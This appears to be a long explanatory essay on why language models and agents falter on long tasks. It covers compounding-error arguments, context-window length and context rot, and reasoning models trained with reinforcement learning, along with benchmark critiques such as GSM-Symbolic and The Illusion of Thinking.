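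The benchmark soon became much easier for models. According to SWE-bench's website, the same group's SWE-agent, which worked in a loop with tools, reached 12.47%. Most researchers then moved to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that an engineer could fix most of them in under an hour, that models had probably seen some in training, and that the harness affected scores as much as the model did. Vals AI, which tests models, now lists SWE-bench as archived, with the 80th-ranked model scoring 57.6%. Smaller models still do poorly at writing a fix in one pass from a long input. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) found that, with 64,000 tokens of input, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none.

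### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models fail on long outputs because of the way they write. His conclusion appeared on a slide from a debate in March 2023 as "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive means that each token a model writes becomes part of its input. LeCun supposed that every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer permanently outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially towards zero as $n$ grows. Training can reduce $e$ but not to zero, so LeCun concluded that a real solution would need a different kind of model.

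A forum user called Razied, quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* (2023), also explained why a model wouldn't recover from a mistake. Models learn from text written by people, so once a model has made a mistake that no person would make, its input no longer resembles its training data and further mistakes become more likely. Razied's example was a chess game against the program Stockfish, in which GPT-4 played 24 legal moves and then proposed three illegal ones, although the prompt contained the complete list of moves.

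The same formula applies to the steps of an agent. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. The horizon length $H$ is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate $s$:

$$p^H=s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H\ln p=\ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

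| Step accuracy $p$ | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

At every per-step accuracy in the table, a long enough task is almost certain to fail, as LeCun argued. But the horizon grows about tenfold from each row to the next. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

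For small error rates, the horizon at 50% is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. To Razied, this meant that an outstanding improvement merely doubled the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same relation optimistically, showing that each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller rise in step accuracy than the last. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps need accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The formula can't show which reading is right, because it doesn't predict how hard the next halving of the error rate will be.

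### The assumptions behind the formula

The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) also grants. What matters is whether real systems meet its assumptions.

According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence between errors is a strong assumption. Errors tend to cluster, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is 99%, for which the formula predicts 37% success at 100 steps and 0.7% at 500. The agent would actually complete 53% of 100-step tasks and 30% of 500-step tasks. Using an average error rate in the formula can therefore greatly underestimate success on long tasks.

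**Constant accuracy.** Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a run went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. A formula that assumes constant accuracy would then overestimate the chance of success. Steps also differ in difficulty. In the database migration, renaming a function is nearly certain to work, but deciding how the new layer should handle a lost connection is not. If there are ten such decisions and the model gets each right 90% of the time, the chance of success is at most about 35%, even if all the hundreds of routine edits succeed.

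Most of the 2023 dispute was about the assumption that a model can't repair its mistakes. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* called LeCun "trivially wrong" because a model that reasons in writing can notice and correct them. The probability of a wrong answer can then fall as well as rise. Razied replied that this didn't answer a second objection, that long texts drift away from what people write. If the model's token choices differ even slightly from the human pattern, a text of $n$ tokens becomes less likely than typical human text by a factor of about $e^{-n\tau}$, where $\tau$ measures the mismatch per token. The post's author answered that an unlikely text can still be good if each continuation makes sense. This seems right for engineering, where a program can be correct even if nobody would have written exactly those lines.

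If an agent with a step accuracy of 99% catches and fixes nine errors in ten before they do damage, its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The agents of 2023 received error messages, and Kinniment and colleagues saw them recover from some mistakes, especially when the message was informative. But the agents often reran the same failing command, so assuming no repair was too harsh for them but not absurd.

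Razied thought that for a model to learn to repair its mistakes, it would need a set of examples of model mistakes and corrections larger than the internet. That applies to a model that learns only by imitation. LeCun, in his slides, and several commenters pointed to having a model learn from the results of its own actions, which produces such examples as the model learns.

The formula assumes that every step is essential, so any error fails the task. But many errors in real work, such as opening an irrelevant file or choosing a clumsy variable name, do no harm. If only 100 of 1,000 steps have to be right, an agent with a step accuracy of 99% succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.004%. The number of essential steps depends on the job, however, and a single bad edit can corrupt a customer's records.

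### Fodor's case for intrinsic limits

James Fodor made a broader case in *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fodor argued that models learn statistical associations between words and don't form explicit symbolic representations, so they struggle with compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways by following abstract rules. Fodor also considered invented facts an intrinsic problem, because a model produces true and false statements by the same process. Fodor thought Auto-GPT's loops showed that models lacked planning and decision-making, and expected a proper design for combining such abilities to take decades of research.

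Fodor also argued that scale would not help for long, estimating that training costs would reach tens of billions of dollars within about five years and citing a projection that high-quality text would run out by 2024 or 2025. Fodor wrote that models would "almost certainly not" exceed people across a wide range of tasks within five or ten years.

The claim about compositionality was the most relevant to multi-step logic, but Fodor knew of no tests of it on GPT-4. The evidence came from earlier models, and later work on multiplication showed that a transformer can fail at a task under one kind of training and succeed under another. The loops are also weak evidence for an intrinsic limit, since the harness or the training might have caused them.

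A reader replied that unreliability would probably stop being a practical problem as companies developed the technology, and estimated, without offering measurements, that current systems had "3-4 9s of reliability" in ordinary use. If that meant 99.9% to 99.99% per step, the formula would give horizons of roughly 700 to 7,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with agents that failed 39 of 48 runs.

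Others shared Fodor's view that something essential was missing. In December, Willison (2023) quoted Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, as saying that current models "aren't going to make it" and that planning was the missing piece. A few months later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that no language model could ever truly plan, whatever its size or training, because information passes through it in one direction without a loop. In his example, GPT-4 was asked to change one number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106, and it got it wrong. One reader objected that a model's output becomes part of its next input, so there is a loop, and that a model can write a plan first and then follow it. The theorems on written reasoning support this objection by ruling out Newport's claim as a general statement about what transformers can compute,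 but they don't show that GPT-4 could plan well.

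## Longer context windows and how much of them models use

Claude 2 fixed fewer bugs in the SWE-bench tests of 2023 when it received more source code. AI companies were quickly lengthening their models' context windows at the time, and researchers began to measure how much of a window a model could use.

### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Three years after GPT-3, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial models with context windows of up to 100,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens in early 2024, according to *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which sells retrieval software. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lists the windows of several models from the end of 2025, and Willison gives the window of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

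| Model | Year | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 4,000 or 16,000 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2023 | 8,000 or 100,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 1.05 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1.05 million |

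The largest commercial context window grew almost 500-fold between 2020 and 2024. Meta advertised a context window of ten million tokens for its open model Llama 4 in 2025, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models of 2026 still have about a million.

### Position encoding

The attention formula does not account for word order, because each score depends only on the contents of two vectors. The mask that hides later tokens gives some indirect information about order, but most models also receive positions explicitly. The 2017 transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding. Many later models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys according to their positions.

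RoPE groups the $d$ entries of a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates pair $i$ by the angle $m\theta_i$, where

$$\theta_i=b^{-2i/d},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

and the base $b$ was originally 10,000. When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, only the difference $(m-n)\theta_i$ affects the score, so the model works with the distance between two tokens. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and separates neighbours clearly. With 128 entries, the last pair turns by only about 1/8,660 of a radian per token, which makes it useful for long distances.

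If a developer trains such a model on texts of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than about 14 degrees during training. In a text of 16,384 tokens it would turn by up to 108 degrees, and training has never adjusted the weights for angles that large.

The simplest remedy is to multiply every position by 2,048/16,384, or one eighth, so that the last token gets the angle that the 2,048th used to have. The developers of LongChat-13B, which Liu and colleagues tested, used this method to extend Meta's LLaMA from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The fastest pair then turns by only 7 degrees between neighbouring tokens, which makes short distances harder to distinguish, so they trained the model further on long texts to compensate. Another remedy is to increase the base $b$, which slows the slow pairs a great deal and the fast ones hardly at all. YaRN also treats fast and slow pairs differently.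 Chroma used it to extend Alibaba's Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens.

### Lost in the middle

Rescaling lets a model handle the positions in a long text, but the model may still overlook much of what the text contains. Liu and colleagues tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, they gave a model 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens. Only one contained the answer, although a search system had ranked the others as relevant. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions in the list and left the rest unchanged.

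Models were most accurate when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when it received only the passage with the answer and 56.1% when it received no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst position, it did worse than when it received none. The version with a 16,000-token window did no better on inputs that fitted both versions.

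A second task used almost no natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models often failed when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the question before the data as well as after it made the models nearly perfect on this task, probably because they could then process each pair with the question already in context. The change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

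### Advertised and effective length

Companies preferred a simpler test, the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long series of unrelated essays and asks the model a question about it. Most models soon scored close to 100%. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching those words.

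*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced 13 harder tasks. A model might have to pick out one needle among near-copies, return several needles at once, follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through the text, or list the most common words. The paper defined effective length as the longest input at which a model's average score stayed above 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and about half scored above that threshold at 32,000 tokens.

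| Model | Advertised | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 64K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 32K |
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 32K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 16K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

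The last row shows how much effective length depends on the threshold. LWM lost 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, far fewer than Mistral, but its effective length was less than 4,000 because its score at 4,000 tokens was already below the 85.6% threshold.

Larger models did better. Yi's 34-billion-weight version scored higher than its 6-billion-weight version at 4,000 tokens and lost less as inputs grew, although both had trained on equally long texts. Training on longer texts generally helped too, but at 256,000 tokens an LWM model trained on texts of up to a million tokens did worse than one trained on texts of up to 512,000. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the million-token model had too little training to adjust to its new rotary base.

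### Questions that share few words with the answer

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle, the sentence the model has to find. In one example, the model is asked which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. The paper defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it kept 85% of its score on very short texts.

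Of 13 models, 11 fell below half their short-text scores at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. GPT-4.1, which has a window of a million tokens, had an effective length of 16,000 tokens. Models trained to reason before answering also lost accuracy steeply on a harder version of the test. Models handled much longer inputs when the question named the museum or building mentioned in the text, which suggests that word matching had hidden the weakness in earlier tests.

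Chroma calculated that 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs require outside knowledge, so the test doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. To try to isolate that effect, Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, all of which answered it but resembled its wording to different degrees. It ran 18 models at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. On short inputs, the better models answered correctly even when the similarity was low. As the input grew, they lost accuracy faster on the less similar needles. Only the amount of irrelevant text changed, so the questions can't have become harder.

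Chroma also added up to four distractors, sentences that resembled the needle but were wrong. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in long inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long windows don't replace retrieval, but it published its code, and its results agree with NoLiMa's.

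Chroma's report made the term "context rot" widely known. Willison (2025) traces the term to a June 2025 comment by Hacker News user Workaccount2, who had noticed that Gemini 2.5's output got worse at around 100,000 tokens, especially after "distractions and dead ends". Hamel (2025), in *P6*, credits Chroma researcher Kelly Hong with the term, but the comment appeared almost a month before the report.

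### Softmax dilution

A common explanation is that every added token takes a share of the attention weights. The Decoder reported that Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this explanation in May 2025 and concluded that trimming irrelevant text always helps. Suppose one relevant token scores $g$ above $n-1$ distractors that all have the same score. Its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

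Solving for the gap that gives a chosen weight yields

$$g=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Tokens $n$ | Weight when $g=10$ | Gap needed for a weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.0 |

The score gap needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a text a thousand times longer needs a gap 6.9 larger. Training can widen the gap by lengthening the query and key vectors, because each score is their dot product. If both vectors become 26% longer, every score is multiplied by about 1.6, and a gap of 10 becomes about 16.

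Distractors that resemble the right token are a harder problem. If ten of them score just 1 below it, the right token gets 21% of the weight, even if the text contains no other tokens. Multiplying all scores by 1.6 raises this only to 33%. To reach 90%, the gap would have to grow to 4.5, and the model would have to learn what distinguishes the right token from its near-copies. A large program contains many near-copies, such as ten functions called `save` in ten different modules. This calculation fits what Chroma and Hsieh and colleagues observed. Yi 34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when its haystack consisted entirely of false needles, and it often returned a value located near the right one.

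### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models still fail when they can find all the information they need. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question that followed it. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem. Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions.

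They then replaced the essays with blank space, which should distract much less. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell by 48%. In a third experiment, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 97% to 47%.

Softmax dilution can't explain the masked result, because the masked tokens received no weight. However, they still increased the distance between the information and the question, and rotary encoding changes attention scores with distance. In another experiment, Du and colleagues kept that distance the same by putting the blank space before both the information and the question. This time the blank tokens could receive attention, and accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

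Each experiment therefore removed one possible cause and left the other in place. In a model with rotary encoding, both masking the filler and keeping the distance short would make the computation almost identical to the one for the short input. So "length alone" fairly describes what a user would notice, but it doesn't identify a third mechanism.

The effect was much smaller in the commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Mistral, one of the small models, did better when it first copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. Its score on school mathematics at 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends NoLiMa to a million characters and makes models cite their evidence, concludes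 instead that the main difficulty is finding the evidence. The two findings can both be right, since Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find.

### What training contributes

Models are trained on few long texts. MPT-30B, another of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens and only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, about 5% of the total. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested whether this explains the loss of information in the middle by training Mistral 7B on artificial questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens that could be anywhere in the text. The loss largely disappeared, with no change to the model's design.

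That is good evidence that the U-shaped curve came mostly from training. The curve also seems to have become less important. Chroma found no notable difference across the 11 needle positions it tested. Modarressi and colleagues found that total length mattered more than the needle's exact position, even when the needle was in the last 2,000 tokens.

Position encoding still contributes to the problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted the rotary encoding, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Accuracy still fell by about half between the two lengths, so the adjustment solved only part of the problem. Even with the adjustment, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 8.3% at 32,000 tokens. Results from the largest models may not apply to the small open models that people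 run on their own machines.

### Agents that fill their own windows

In all these tests, the model receives a finished text, whereas an agent decides what to read and its context grows with every decision. Zeng and colleagues adapted 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and enlarged the simulated accounts and databases so that an agent needed to read between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Each model had 75 attempts at each size.

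| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Single questions can't reveal some of these kinds of errors. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. A third correctly read a vibration value of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The first agent never had the information it needed, while the other two had it in their context windows but failed to use it properly.

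The table overstates the effect of length, however, because tasks with more courses also have more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the whole task. The harness also cut off the oldest text when a history exceeded the model's window. At the 128,000-token size, Claude's attempts averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and it had to fetch lost information again. Window size alone was a poor predictor of performance, since Gemini had by far the largest window but the lowest score of the three commercial models at most sizes.

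In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that searched the web or a fixed collection of documents for answers. The models had windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens but often stopped long before filling them, either giving up or offering an answer despite expressing uncertainty about it in their reasoning. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended in one of these two ways, and none ended because the model ran out of context or turns.

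Longer attempts may simply involve harder questions, so Xia and colleagues gave each question five attempts. They found the same failures on questions that the model usually answered. They then had another model label each step as making progress or struggling. Among attempts of similar length, those with more unsuccessful steps were more likely to end early. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching lowered the rate of early endings only from 58.2% to 57.8%. When the harness replaced the long history with a summary, the rate fell to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, although the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls. An agent's own failed attempts appear to do more harm than the same amount of neutral text, much as models make more errors after seeing their earlier errors.

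### Scores of newer models

By mid-2026 models did much better on very long inputs. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reported results from Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a description of a network of randomly named points and traces connections through it. The F1 score falls when the model misses correct points or returns wrong ones. On searches outwards from a starting point, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. When the model only had to find points directly linked to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards.

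Given these scores, the results of 2023 and 2024 no longer describe the strongest models. A model that lost facts in the middle of 3,000 tokens, or that failed at 32,000 as half the models in RULER did, couldn't trace a network through 256,000 tokens. The drop at a million tokens is harder to interpret because, as Chroma points out, the network grows with the input.

GraphWalks gives the exact name of the starting point, so the model can match names, which NoLiMa was designed to prevent. A good GraphWalks score therefore doesn't show that a model will connect Helsinki with the Kiasma museum across a million tokens. Claude's scores also don't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. That is more than its window holds, so this depends partly on notes and summaries.

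### Long inputs of code

Source code could be easier for models to handle than essays because its names are exact and so easy to match, or harder because many names recur and the meaning of a line often depends on a distant file. *LongCodeU* (2025) tested nine models on tasks such as finding a function in a long program or working out which functions depend on each other. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models had windows of 128,000 to a million. Relations between functions were the hardest part. *LoCoBench* (2025) extends such tests to inputs of up to a million tokens in ten programming languages, using artificially generated projects.

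Du and colleagues' tests included HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. With 30,000 masked tokens between the function's description and the instruction to write it, Llama's score fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score fell only from 68.3% to 65.2%, and Gemini 2.0's from 86.0% to 84.2%. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Because results differ so much between models and tasks, engineers have good reason to measure effective length on their own code.

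### Measuring effective length on a codebase

Jarmak recommends repeated runs and comparing results item by item, and separates failures to retrieve evidence from failures to use it. Combined with the designs above, this gives a practical test:

1. Write 100 questions about the program with answers that a script can check. Some should name the function concerned, and others should describe only what it does, as in NoLiMa. Include some that require two or three files.
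2. Give the model only the files it needs, about 8,000 tokens in all, and record its score.
3. Ask the same questions with 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. Fill the extra space with other files from the same program, since unrelated text would leave out the realistic distractors. Spread the needed files over the beginning, middle and end.
4. Compare each question with itself at different lengths. Repeat the runs near the point where accuracy starts to fall, because with 100 questions a score of 85% has a margin of about 7 points either way.
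5. Take the longest input at which the model keeps 85% of its short-input score. If the job requires a particular level of reliability, use that as a fixed threshold instead.
6. For each new failure on a long input, repeat the relevant lines directly before the question to check whether the model had overlooked them.

One round uses 68 million input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million, so the input costs about $540, and the output is extra. Reused input costs $0.20 per million, so the bill falls to roughly $150 if all the questions share one 512,000-token text and the server caches it.

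The result applies to one model, one codebase and one kind of question. An engineer who plans to use an agent should also test it with a realistic history. The engineer can give the agent the same small repair twice, once with an empty history and once after 200,000 tokens from an earlier session, including its failed commands, and run the program's tests to check each repair.

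## Models trained to reason at length, and tests of many simple steps

An agent's own failed attempts can spoil its later work long before its context window is full. The damage depends partly on whether the model checks what it has written. Until 2024, models learned to write out steps mainly by imitating worked solutions. AI companies then began to train reasoning models, which attempt problems during training and learn from whether their answers are right.

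### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known result or code that has tests.

OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model of this kind. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more reasoning per problem, but each further gain of the same size took several times as much computing as the one before. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier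 ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. The post didn't describe the training algorithm, and OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from users.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, published a full method in January. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each of up to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and up to 65,536 after that. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Each attempt $i$ then received an advantage

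$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. The four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the four and lowers it in the twelve, with limits on how far the model can move in one update. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the question teaches the model nothing.

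The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although the reward didn't depend on length. It began to check results, reconsider earlier steps and try alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The reinforcement learning included no examples of this behaviour, though the model's earlier training text presumably included people correcting themselves.

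R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on general tasks.

In 2023 Razied doubted that a model could ever get enough examples of its own mistakes and corrections to learn from. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in all, and the model produced its own errors and corrections during them. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so training can also reinforce a bad step in an attempt that still reached the right answer.

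### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

A better exam score might come from better reasoning or from having seen similar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, tried to separate the two. They turned 100 questions from the school mathematics set GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with one or two extra clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10.

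A last set of problems added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models, including two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview:

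| Model | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models don't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The evidence for this is uneven. Changing names and numbers barely lowered GPT-4o's score from the 95% it had achieved on the original 100 questions. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which may mean that some had seen GSM8K in training. But Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the drop isn't statistically significant under an alternative test that other researchers proposed.

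The paper also emphasizes how much each model's score varied between versions. For Gemma2-9b-it, the standard deviation across the 50 sets was 3.0 points. This spread isn't surprising, because a model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 100 through luck alone. But it does mean that the small models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong, which a pupil who had mastered the method would rarely do.

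The added clauses had a much larger effect on small models and none on o1-preview, the newest model in the study, so that result can't support a general claim about language models. The irrelevant clause gives stronger evidence, because even o1-preview lost 15 points. In one case the question gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, and the model took 10% off. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so a model may treat every clause as something to calculate with. Bug reports and log files contain many irrelevant facts, which a model used in engineering has to ignore.

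### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), several of the same Apple researchers then tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of $n$ pieces, which takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

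"The Illusion of Thinking" tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, or roughly 100 to 200 moves. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

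Two other observations seemed to point to a deeper limit. Near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, models wrote less reasoning than on slightly easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also didn't improve when the prompt contained the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

### The replies

Critics soon pointed out that some of the tests were impossible. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a commentary on the paper, quotes a user who repeated the Hanoi test and counted ten tokens per move. The commentary also gives the models' output limits, which include their reasoning. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is more than Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025),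 $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if $k$ is at least 4 or $N$ is at most $2k-1$, so six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three.

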